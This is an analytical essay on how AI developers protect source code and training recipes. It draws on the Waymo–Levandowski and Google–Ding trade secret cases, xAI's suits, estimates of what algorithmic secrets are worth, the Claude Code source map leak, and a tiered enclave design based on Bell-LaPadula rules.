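Levandowski resigned in January 2016, and Uber bought his new company, Otto, that August. In December a parts supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email. The email included a drawing of a circuit board for Uber that, according to Waymo, closely resembled Waymo's own design.

The design server ran Subversion, which can restrict read access by directory. Anyone with access to the whole repository can fetch all of it with one command, so someone could have downloaded the 14,000 files without choosing each one.

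Uber used Google's treatment of the server against Waymo. It cited an email in which the engineer who maintained the server wrote that the designs were considered so low in value that the team had thought of hosting them outside Google's own systems. This was a good argument under the reasonable measures test, because a company that places little value on its files usually won't do much to protect them. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial and before a jury could rule on the argument, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

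The criminal case didn't settle the question either. A grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts in August 2019, and in March 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document tracking the project's progress, not the designs from the server. Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 but let him delay serving the sentence until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

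A need-to-know rule would probably have given Levandowski access to most of what he took, since he was one of the project's managers and worked on its lidar. Expiring access might have been a better safeguard. He had to look up how to reach the server and install the software for it, which suggests that he wasn't using it for his daily work. If his access had lapsed after 90 days without renewal, he would have had to ask a colleague for it, with a reason, about six weeks before he resigned. He could have invented a reason, but the request would at least have been on record.

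### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. He copied text and screenshots from documents on Google's internal network into Apple's Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google account. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, he uploaded 129 files on May 21, 2022, and nearly 600 by July. He continued uploading files until May 2, 2023.

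The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories covering Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from purchased graphics chips (GPUs), the software that manages both, and a custom network card. It describes them mostly as specifications and design documents. The case is therefore about internal documents rather than code from Piper, Google's repository, and it doesn't show that Piper's access lists failed.

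It still matters for code. A design document often explains a method more clearly than the program does, and in fewer pages.

News reports give very different figures for how much Ding took, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 | Confidential files, in prosecutors' original account |
| More than 1,000 | Unique files with confidential information, in the 2025 indictment |
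| 1,255 | Documents he uploaded, according to the government after the trial |
| About 14,000 | Pages in those documents |
| 4,374 | Screenshots among them |
| 2,425 | Pages that the government said contained trade secrets |
| 105 | Documents that the government called trade secrets |

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the engineer transferred over 14,000 files, but "files" is almost certainly a mistake for "pages". The Wire China and Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* both give the figure in pages, and 14,000 pages across 1,255 documents is a plausible average of about 11 pages each. The 14,000 in the Levandowski case did refer to files, and the similarity is a coincidence.

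### How Google missed it

Google had software to detect confidential material leaving its network. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the details the software relied on, such as a document's author and the folder it came from. The material that reached Ding's personal account looked like an employee's own notes.

The volume of records made Ding's uploads harder to spot. According to The Wire China, the software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records six million events a day. At that rate, his 1,255 uploads were about one in 1.7 million events over the period. But he made them in bursts, and a company that counts uploads per person should notice 129 uploads to a personal account in one day, whatever the files contain.

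Google nearly caught Ding in December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case.

Ding was in China at the time, raising money for an AI company he had founded there. At his request, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office in California. The indictment says that Google's systems generate an "Impossible Location Signal" when an employee's badge and network address are in different places. According to The Wire China, Google failed to notice the discrepancy in Ding's case.

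At the end of December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his startup to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour, searched his past activity, and found the uploads, the earliest of them 19 months old. As in two of Apple's cases, the evidence was already in the logs, but the company found it only after something else prompted a search.

This monitoring would have been easier if fewer people had access. Google can't have people check millions of uploads a day, but if only 200 people could open a set of chip specifications, a security team could review every large upload by those 200 people.

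### 160,000 readers

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect them. They told the jury that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the figure included contractors. Either way, most of the company must have had access to them.

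The defense's figure is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which says that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose job duties related to them. Google's logs show that Ding was denied access to several documents he tried to open in his last days at the company, so some restrictions did exist. But if the defense's figure was right, the indictment's description can't have been true of all 105 documents.

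The defense also argued that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice and that Google had marked others confidential for no good reason, including a picture of a cartoon. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that nobody at Google seemed to know what the labeling system was. He also said that some of the information was already public in Google's patents, which would defeat a trade secret claim to it however well Google had guarded its documents.

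Prosecutors could point to many other measures. Google required every employee to sign a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct and to take security training. It logged network activity, used two-factor authentication, and kept guards and badge readers at its buildings. These measures guard against outsiders or rely on employees' promises, and none of them limits what an employee may read.

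An open company depends heavily on such promises, and on employees understanding them. When FBI agents asked Ding whether his screenshots broke Google's rules, he said he thought "confidential" meant confidential from competitors. His answer was self-serving, but it describes how an open company treats its secrets. The judge kept the interview from the jury because the agents hadn't read Ding his rights.

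According to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria allowed James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer, to testify about best practices and the compromises companies make when they design trade secret protections, but not about what Google itself had done. A jury could therefore conclude either that a company had reasonable grounds to leave documents open or that it had been careless.

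### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

On January 29, 2026, after about three hours, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

The verdict is only limited evidence about open access. The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets that Ding had stolen. To convict him on every count, they needed to find a properly protected trade secret in each of the seven categories, but they did not have to accept all 105 documents. The defense said that "many" of the documents were widely open, and the jurors could have agreed about some of those and still convicted him. The verdict does show that such a case can succeed when a company leaves a good deal of related material open to most of its staff.

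On June 29, Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In the part of the order that MLex quotes, which deals with intent, Chhabria wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company when he uploaded the files. The order left the jury's findings on reasonable measures in place, even though 160,000 people had read access.

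The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after those dealings began. Chhabria doubted that this was a new theft, since Ding was only moving material he had already stolen.

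The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in China's government, and thought the evidence suggested only a later wish "to make money off the Chinese government".

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1. Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit, and gave him a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release.

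Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. One figure is presumably a typo. The lower one is somewhat more likely because Miller also reported on the trial for MLex, a specialist legal news service, but only the court's judgment could settle it.

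Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (October 2026). A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but a published appeal decision on Google's protections would matter to every company that leaves its documents open to employees.

### Could the documents reproduce Google's system?

The defense called Steve Novak, a principal engineer at Bay2Sierra Silicon Service, who found it "very implausible" that anyone could copy Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that he accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors. *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that he considered the value minimal. Ding's lawyer Lora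 Krsulich compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions Google had spent building its systems.

Prosecutors replied that their own experts had said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. They could also quote Ding's company, which had written that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

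These positions are closer than they seem, because a competitor may be unable to copy a system from its documents and still save a year by learning which designs worked. Trade secret law requires only that the information be valuable because it is secret, so Novak's main point was not a defense, even if it was correct.

Ding's sales pitch is weak evidence of what the documents were worth, because founders exaggerate. One Chinese investment firm turned down Ding and his partner at the time because too many technical points were missing. Earlier, a recruiter had relayed an employer's worry that Google's systems were so specific to the company that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the documents to anybody, or even opened them after the upload, so nobody has tested how much they would help.

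### Whether narrower access would have stopped Ding

According to the indictment, Ding's job entitled him to confidential information about Google's AI data centers in general, including their hardware, software and the models they ran. A need-to-know rule would have been stricter. The table compares the seven categories of trade secret with what is known about his work. The last column is a judgment, because the public record doesn't describe his tasks in detail.

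| Documents about | Connection with Ding's job | Would need-to-know have admitted him? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU machines and the software that manages them | His main work | Yes |
| TPU machines and the software that manages them | He worked on TPUs too, according to The Wire China | Probably to some of it |
| The internal design of the TPU chip | He wrote software, though some programmers need a chip's instruction set | Probably only to small parts |
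| The network card's chip and software | It connected the machines he worked on | Perhaps to the software |

Need-to-know rules might therefore have kept Ding away from much of what he took, particularly the chip designs, but they would not have prevented the theft. His plans in China involved buying Nvidia GPUs and writing software to run thousands of them together, so the documents most relevant to his business were also the ones he had the strongest work reasons to see.

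Stopping the copying itself would have been more effective. Ding got the documents out of Google by pasting their text into a private application and sending the result to a private account from the same laptop. In an enclave that blocked both steps, he would have had to photograph his screen, as one of Apple's engineers allegedly did, and photographing 14,000 pages would have taken much longer.

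Broad access matters more when a thief takes over an account because, if Ding's defense was right, many of the documents could be reached from any of 160,000 accounts. His conviction is not evidence of how often such thefts happen, since these thieves seldom face a jury.

### xAI's suits over its source code

xAI's suits concern code directly. In August 2025 the company sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs about two weeks after he resigned.

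The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. It alleged that another engineer had sent source code to his own devices with AirDrop, the method former Apple engineer Xiaolang Zhang admitted using.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised complaint. She dismissed that complaint on June 15 without allowing another revision, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In her view, asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it didn't decide whether any engineer had taken code.

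Narrower access would have only partly helped xAI, because engineers who build a model need to read much of the code that trains it, and xAI was a young company where people probably worked on many things at once. xAI doesn't seem to have said publicly how it divides its code, so it is unclear whether the engineers could read all of it or only what they worked on.

Lin's reasoning does lend some support to need-to-know. A company that finds its files on a former employee's laptop has good evidence, as Google did. It has far less when the employee remembers how the code works and answers a new colleague's questions. Trade secret law can cover remembered secrets too, but remembering them leaves no log entries. Ding made a similar distinction in 2022, when his business partner asked whether a Google system was confidential. He answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once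 a person had left the job.

Trade secret law can protect information that departing employees carry in their memory, but a company often can't prove that they took or used it. Contracts, labels and logs protect the files. A company can limit what engineers remember only by limiting what they read, and one that lets all its engineers read its training code has given up that protection.

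## Which secrets AI developers' source code holds

Limiting what engineers can read is worth the trouble only if the code contains something a rival or a criminal could use. At a company that builds frontier AI models, many files don't. A function that converts file formats would be of little use to either, while one number in a settings file may be the result of months of experiments.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, offers a way to tell such files apart. It covers techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, but not model weights or raw datasets. Its criteria are how large an insight is, how many employees need it, where it exists, whether outsiders can detect it, how easily it transfers to other systems, and how long it stays valuable.

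### What the repositories contain

The table covers three of these questions for each part of a frontier developer's code: how large it is, how long it stays valuable, and how easily it transfers to other systems. It also lists who could use each part. The entries are mostly judgments, because no developer seems to have published an inventory.

| Contents | Who could use it | Size | How fast it ages | Does it work elsewhere? |
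|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Companies that train large models | Often a few hundred lines | Years for a major idea, months for a refinement | Usually |
| Training recipes and settings | The same companies, and small teams for some recipes | A few lines to a few thousand | Months | Partly, since the best settings depend on the model and data |
| Data processing | Companies with similar raw data | Thousands of lines | Slowly | Mostly |
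| Reinforcement learning environments | Companies that train models by trial and error | Small individually, large as a collection | Until models solve the tasks | Mostly |
| Distributed training and serving software | Companies with similar hardware | Tens of thousands of lines or more | With each generation of chips | Often only after much rewriting |
| Product code | Makers of competing products, and attackers looking for flaws | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Weeks or months | Largely |
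| Passwords and keys | Anyone | One line | Until the company changes them | Only against the company itself |

A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside it. In a mixture-of-experts architecture, for example, each piece of text passes through only part of the model, which saves computing power. Architecture is hard to confine to the training team because the engineers who run the finished model also need to know it. Outsiders can sometimes infer parts of it from the model's answers and speed, and a thief who takes the weights learns some of it.

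A training recipe is the techniques and settings a developer uses to train a model. Recipes for pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, are useful mainly to companies that can afford a large training run. Post-training recipes, which improve the model afterwards, need much less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a small team could apply one to a model that anyone can download.

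Data processing code cleans and selects the training text. The choice of filters can noticeably change how well a model performs, and a rival that collects similar text could apply the same filters. The text itself is normally too large to keep in a code repository.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. An environment consists of a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program that scores each attempt. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that companies that learn from other developers' models will probably still have to build their own reinforcement learning infrastructure. A stolen collection of environments could therefore save a rival a lot of work.

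Distributed training software splits a training run across thousands of chips, and serving software runs the finished model for customers. Both depend heavily on the company's own chips, network and storage.

Passwords and keys don't belong in a repository, but people leave them there. SC Magazine lists encryption keys and API keys (passwords that programs use) among the things source code can contain. A thief can use them without knowing anything about AI. The company should scan its code for passwords and keys and replace any it finds. This protects it better than restricting access to the directory, because old clones may still contain the original passwords and keys.

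### The case for closing some of it

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the prospect of human-level AI by about 2027. He argued that developers were already working out the methods for such a system, so the methods needed protection years before the weights did. He expected those methods to matter more, within a few years, than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought stealing them didn't require a spy operation, because people discussed them at San Francisco parties.

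Later writers have mostly agreed that developers neglect this kind of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that algorithmic secrets probably get less attention than weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and there are probably more cases that are not public. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the essay's forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected.

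The argument for closing code to most employees has four premises:

1. Some methods are worth large amounts of computing power.
2. They are small enough to steal easily.
3. Someone who reads the code can understand them.
4. Rivals don't already have them.

If all four are true of a method, the company has a reason to limit access to the code to people who need it. The premises don't show that the limit is worth the delay it causes, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the costs of protecting algorithmic secrets among its open questions.

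### What a method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power as one with current methods. If a training run costs the developer with current methods $200 million, the other would spend about $570 million to train an equally good model.

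That overstates the value of secrets, because many of the improvements behind the estimate had been published. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) try to separate shared progress from each company's own advantage. Using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, depended on the computing power used in training, the period of release, and the company that made it.

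By one set of estimates, ten times the computing power would raise a model's score from 20% to about 36%. A company counts as ten times as efficient as small developers if its models outscore theirs by that much with the same computing power in the same period. DeepSeek was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times.

In the best models, however, computing power accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. It had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5. The evidence up to early 2025 therefore went against Aschenbrenner's claim that methods would matter more than a much larger cluster, although his prediction was about later years.

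The company advantages don't directly measure secrets in code either, because they include good datasets, engineering skill and help from a stronger model. Even after the researchers allowed for company and date, efficiency varied 41-fold between the major developers' more and less efficient models. Either a company's recipes differ a lot from one model to the next or the estimates are very noisy. The researchers also calculated computing power from a model's size and the amount of its training text, which probably leaves out most reinforcement learning.

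Reinforcement learning is the best example in support of Aschenbrenner's view. A few months after his essay, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations.

### Small enough to steal, clear enough to use

Suppose a developer keeps these invented settings in a file that every engineer can read:

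```
experts        = 64
learning_rate  = 0.00012
data.web       = 0.52
data.code      = 0.31
data.math      = 0.17
```

The last three lines give the share of each kind of training text. If the company found these shares by testing 200 mixtures, each in an experiment that used 1% of the computing power of the final run, the experiments together used twice as much computing power as the final run. A thief could get the result by memorizing the three lines.

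The example is plausible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers must run experiments to develop and test new methods, and that some of these experiments involve training large models. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments.

Some valuable methods are less compact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast tricks that take a few sentences to explain with training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. But even a large pipeline is small compared with a model's weights and fits on a laptop.

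Source code also contains less than its author knows. A reader can see that 31% of the training text is code, but not whether 35% would have been much worse. The repository's history may supply some of this knowledge, because it shows which values the company tried and abandoned. The reader would still need similar data to use the mixture, and the best mixture for one model may not suit another.

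Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards.

### Ideas that travel with people

Access lists on code can't stop people from talking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, and those at their workshop consistently treated human sources as the most serious threat. Participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Employees also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

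Compartments can still limit how much each person is able to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them the central principle for protecting insights and give the example of an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret recipe performs with different mixtures. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At a company that practices need-to-know, the recipe's owners send her a summary of how the results vary with the data. If she later joins a rival, she can reveal only the summary.

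The example works only if the owners know what she needs. If they leave out a result because they think it's unimportant, she may choose the wrong data without learning why. Compartments also do little to stop the recipe's authors from taking it to a rival, and they are probably the people rivals most want to hire.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals can also work out a method for themselves. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers followed o1 with reasoning models within months. Knowing that something works encourages others to work on it, even if they don't know how it works.

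The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behind closed models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. For its main measure, Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index.

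| What the comparison covers | When | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Another combined index, for one model (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
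| Cybersecurity tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two combined measures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. GLM-5.2 took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4, and a stronger closed model was already available by then.

Developers can catch up with a rival partly without knowing its methods, so a lag of a few months doesn't prove that algorithmic secrets get out that quickly. A developer can collect a rival model's answers and train its own model on them, which is loosely called distillation. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to do this with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Restricting employees'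 access to the training code doesn't prevent this, because the copying goes through the public product.

Rediscovery is also slower than theft. Rivals usually start work when they see a finished product, and Epoch AI assumes that they then need perhaps three months for a new training run. A thief who can read the code may learn of a method months before any product uses it. If a lead lasts only four months, early theft could remove all of it. By the eight-month rule, four months of progress in methods is equivalent to having 1.4 times the computing power, so the loss would be real but not overwhelming.

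Stolen methods would help some rivals much more than others. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Even with all of Anthropic's methods, those two would still have only about a tenth of its computing power. To make up for that with better methods alone, their methods would need to be about 27 months ahead of Anthropic's. The danger is greater from a rival with similar computing power, or from a government that can supply it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives another reason, citing research that found many improvements in methods help more when a model uses more computing power.

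### Code that works only at home

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also suggests why some advantages might not spread. A company may keep a method secret or rely on data that only it has, or the method may suit only its own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. The experts in Linwei Ding's trial disagreed over a similar question, whether anyone could rebuild Google's system from the stolen documents.

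This objection is strongest for distributed training and serving software, because a program that moves data between thousands of Google's own chips is of little direct use to a company that rents Nvidia's. It is much weaker for architecture and settings, which a competent engineer can rewrite for another system in a few days. AI coding tools have probably made even the larger programs easier to adapt, so a company shouldn't rely on its code being hard to move.

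If much of the infrastructure is hard to use elsewhere, a company can leave it open to most engineers and restrict access to the recipes. But infrastructure code sometimes contains methods too, such as doing calculations with fewer digits to save memory, so someone would have to check for them before opening the directory.

### Microsoft's answer after SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds, which many large organizations used. The attack affected Microsoft, which disclosed on December 31 that one internal account had viewed source code in a number of repositories but had no permission to change any (Microsoft, 2020).

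Microsoft said that it makes source code viewable within the company, an approach it calls inner source, and does "not rely on the secrecy of source code" for the security of its products. Its security planning assumes that attackers know the code, so it did not think that someone reading the code increased the risk. In February 2021, Microsoft (2021) reported that its investigation had ended and had found no evidence that the attackers reached customer data or the systems that run its services.

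A product's safety shouldn't depend on nobody knowing how it works, because then one leak makes every copy unsafe. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that the security field has moved toward openness despite companies' appeals to trade secrets, and that this doesn't appear to have crippled the industry.

But Microsoft was talking about the security of its products. Someone who reads the code that checks passwords still can't log in to a customer's account, whereas someone who reads a training recipe already has the secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company can have strong product security but weak security for its trade secrets. An AI developer could sensibly follow Microsoft's practice for product code and most infrastructure, and still restrict access to its training recipes.

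### The Claude Code leak

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant and one of its main products. Customers install Claude Code from npm, a public library of software packages. Companies usually scramble closed-source code before publishing it there. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the version that Anthropic released on March 30 also included a source map, a file for translating the scrambled code back into the original.

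Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on March 31. Within hours, people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). By the time Anthropic withdrew the package, users had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

The source map exposed nearly 2,000 files and over 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these included the design of the agent, its connections to other tools, and the logic it uses to carry out tasks. Readers also found the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and unreleased features. According to BeyondMachines, one subsystem, "Undercover Mode", was meant to stop the assistant from revealing internal code names when employees used it on open-source projects. None of these accounts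 mentions model weights or training code among the exposed material.

In Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026), Anthropic said the release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials. It called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is accurate in that nobody broke in, but the release still ended the code's secrecy by making it available to every rival at once.

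The leak fits the four premises only in part. The code was easy to copy, since the source map was only 60 megabytes, and engineers quickly worked out what it did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would count part of it as algorithmic insight, because their definition includes scaffolding, the software around a model that improves its results. A rival could study how Anthropic divides a long task into steps and what it tells the model at each one. But nobody seems to have measured how much computing power this knowledge is equivalent to, and its effect would be hard to separate from the quality of the Claude models.

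Rivals may also have had this information already. A similar source map had exposed an earlier version in February 2025, according to BeyondMachines, and anyone could already observe how the finished product behaved. Details of the unreleased features were probably the newest information, but they lost value as soon as Anthropic released or dropped those features.

The leak has done no obvious damage so far. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. The leak may have helped the developers of those models, but there is no public evidence that it did, and it evidently didn't keep Anthropic's business from reaching that size. This is weak evidence about the harm from a leak of training recipes, whose effects would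 appear in rivals' models months later and would be hard to trace.

Anthropic's own release process published Claude Code's source code, so restricting which employees could read it would not have prevented the leak. Restricting what the release process could read would have limited how much it could expose. A build machine that can read a whole monorepo might publish a training recipe by mistake, which can't happen if the machine can read only the product's own code.

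## How AI developers separate training code, model code and weights

A company can go further than restricting a single build machine by keeping its most secret work in an enclave, a separate computing environment with its own accounts, network boundary and rules for what may enter and leave. Several AI developers have described parts of this arrangement, mostly for model weights, but they have published much less about which engineers may read which code.

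### The parts of an enclave

Suppose an invented AI developer has 1,000 engineers and keeps its training recipes in an enclave that 80 of them may enter. Lena, a researcher, is one of the 80. The enclave has:

- Separate accounts. Lena signs in with an account that works nowhere else. A thief who takes over her ordinary account can read her email but not the recipes.
- A network boundary. Machines inside can connect only to addresses on a short list, so a program that tries to send a recipe to a private cloud account gets no connection.
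- Separate build and training machines. Build servers outside never read the recipes, so their logs and caches can't contain them.
- Separate data stores. The repository, its search index, experiment results and agent transcripts all stay inside.
- Reviewed routes in and out. On the way in, a program copies approved versions of public packages and of the company's shared libraries. On the way out, a second person checks each file.

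Closing a repository restricts only who may read the code, and each reader then has a clone on a laptop. In an enclave, readers can see everything they need but cannot easily copy it out, though they can still remember it or photograph their screens.

The data stores are probably the easiest part to get wrong. If the 80 researchers discuss their experiments in the company's ordinary chat program, much of the information the enclave is meant to protect will be stored outside it.

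### Four tiers and a one-way rule

The company has more to protect than recipes, so it sorts its material into four access tiers, levels of sensitivity that decide who may read what:

| Tier | Contents | Where the company keeps it | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product code | The chat app and the service customers' programs call | The shared monorepo | 1,000 |
| 2. Training infrastructure | Software that splits a training run across chips | A separate repository | 300 |
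| 3. Model recipes | Architecture, data mixture, settings | A repository in the enclave | 80 |
| 4. Weights | Finished and partly trained models | Storage in a smaller enclave | 10, plus the programs that train and run models |

Two rules govern traffic between the tiers. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked them out in the early 1970s for US military computers:

1. No reading up. An account may read a file only if the account's tier is at least as high as the file's.
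2. No writing down. An account may write to a file only if the file's tier is at least as high as the account's.

The second rule is needed because the first doesn't stop a program running under Lena's account from copying a recipe into a tier 1 file, which everybody may read. If the program came from a malicious package, Lena might not know what it had done.

Together, the rules let information move only within a tier or to a higher one. To move something from file A to file B, an account has to read A, so the account's tier is at least A's. It also has to write to B, so B's tier is at least the account's, and therefore at least A's. This holds for every further step, so nothing in tier 3 can reach tier 2 or tier 1, however many accounts pass it along.

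Importing code means reading it, so a recipe may import a library from tier 2, but the library may not import the recipe. The company can write its code to suit this:

```
# tier 2: training/runner.py
def train(model, data, chips):
    ...

# tier 3: recipes/next_model.py
from training.runner import train
train(model=NextModel(), data=mixture, chips=20000)
```

The `train` function accepts any model, so Omar, who maintains it, can make it faster without knowing what `NextModel` contains. Code developed in one open repository is often less cleanly separated. If `runner.py` contains special cases for particular models, the company has to move them into the recipes before it can separate the tiers.

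Ordinary work routinely breaks the second rule. A training run saves partly trained weights and reads them again after a crash, so it needs a tier 4 account. But Lena, in tier 3, needs the run's test scores to know whether her recipe worked, so the scores have to come down from tier 4. The chat app, in tier 1, needs answers from a model whose weights are in tier 4, so the company couldn't sell its model if it applied the rule strictly.

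Bell and LaPadula allowed for this by exempting certain trusted programs from the second rule. The server that runs the model would be one, because it reads the weights and sends out only text. OpenAI faced the same problem when it proposed ways to protect its infrastructure in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, weights are exposed to attack because the model has to be online for people to use it. Rivals who distill a model from its answers also rely on the text the server sends out.

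The rules also protect only secrecy. They let an engineer in tier 2 write code that later runs inside the enclave, next to the recipes. The network boundary should stop that code from sending anything out, but the code could still ruin a training run, so the company has to review what enters the enclave as well as what leaves it.

### When a fix has to go down

Lena's training run crashes because a tier 2 function divides the rows of a table among the chips and rounds down, which leaves some rows without a chip. She changes it to round up:

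```
- rows = total // chips
+ rows = -(-total // chips)   # next_model has 61 experts
```

Product teams that train small models use the same function, so Omar needs the fix too. Lena's enclave account can't write to his repository, and her comment gives away a detail of the new model's architecture. The fix has to take a longer route:

1. Lena corrects a copy of the function inside the enclave so that her run can continue.
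2. She submits the change for export, without the history of the enclave's repository.
3. A second person with tier 3 access checks the code, the comment, the tests and the commit message. He deletes the comment and replaces the real table sizes in the test with invented ones.
4. The export program saves the result as a new commit in tier 2, and Omar reviews it like any other change.
5. The corrected library comes back into the enclave with the next routine copy, and Lena deletes her own version.

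Omar can't do the third step, because only someone who knows the recipe can tell which numbers give it away.

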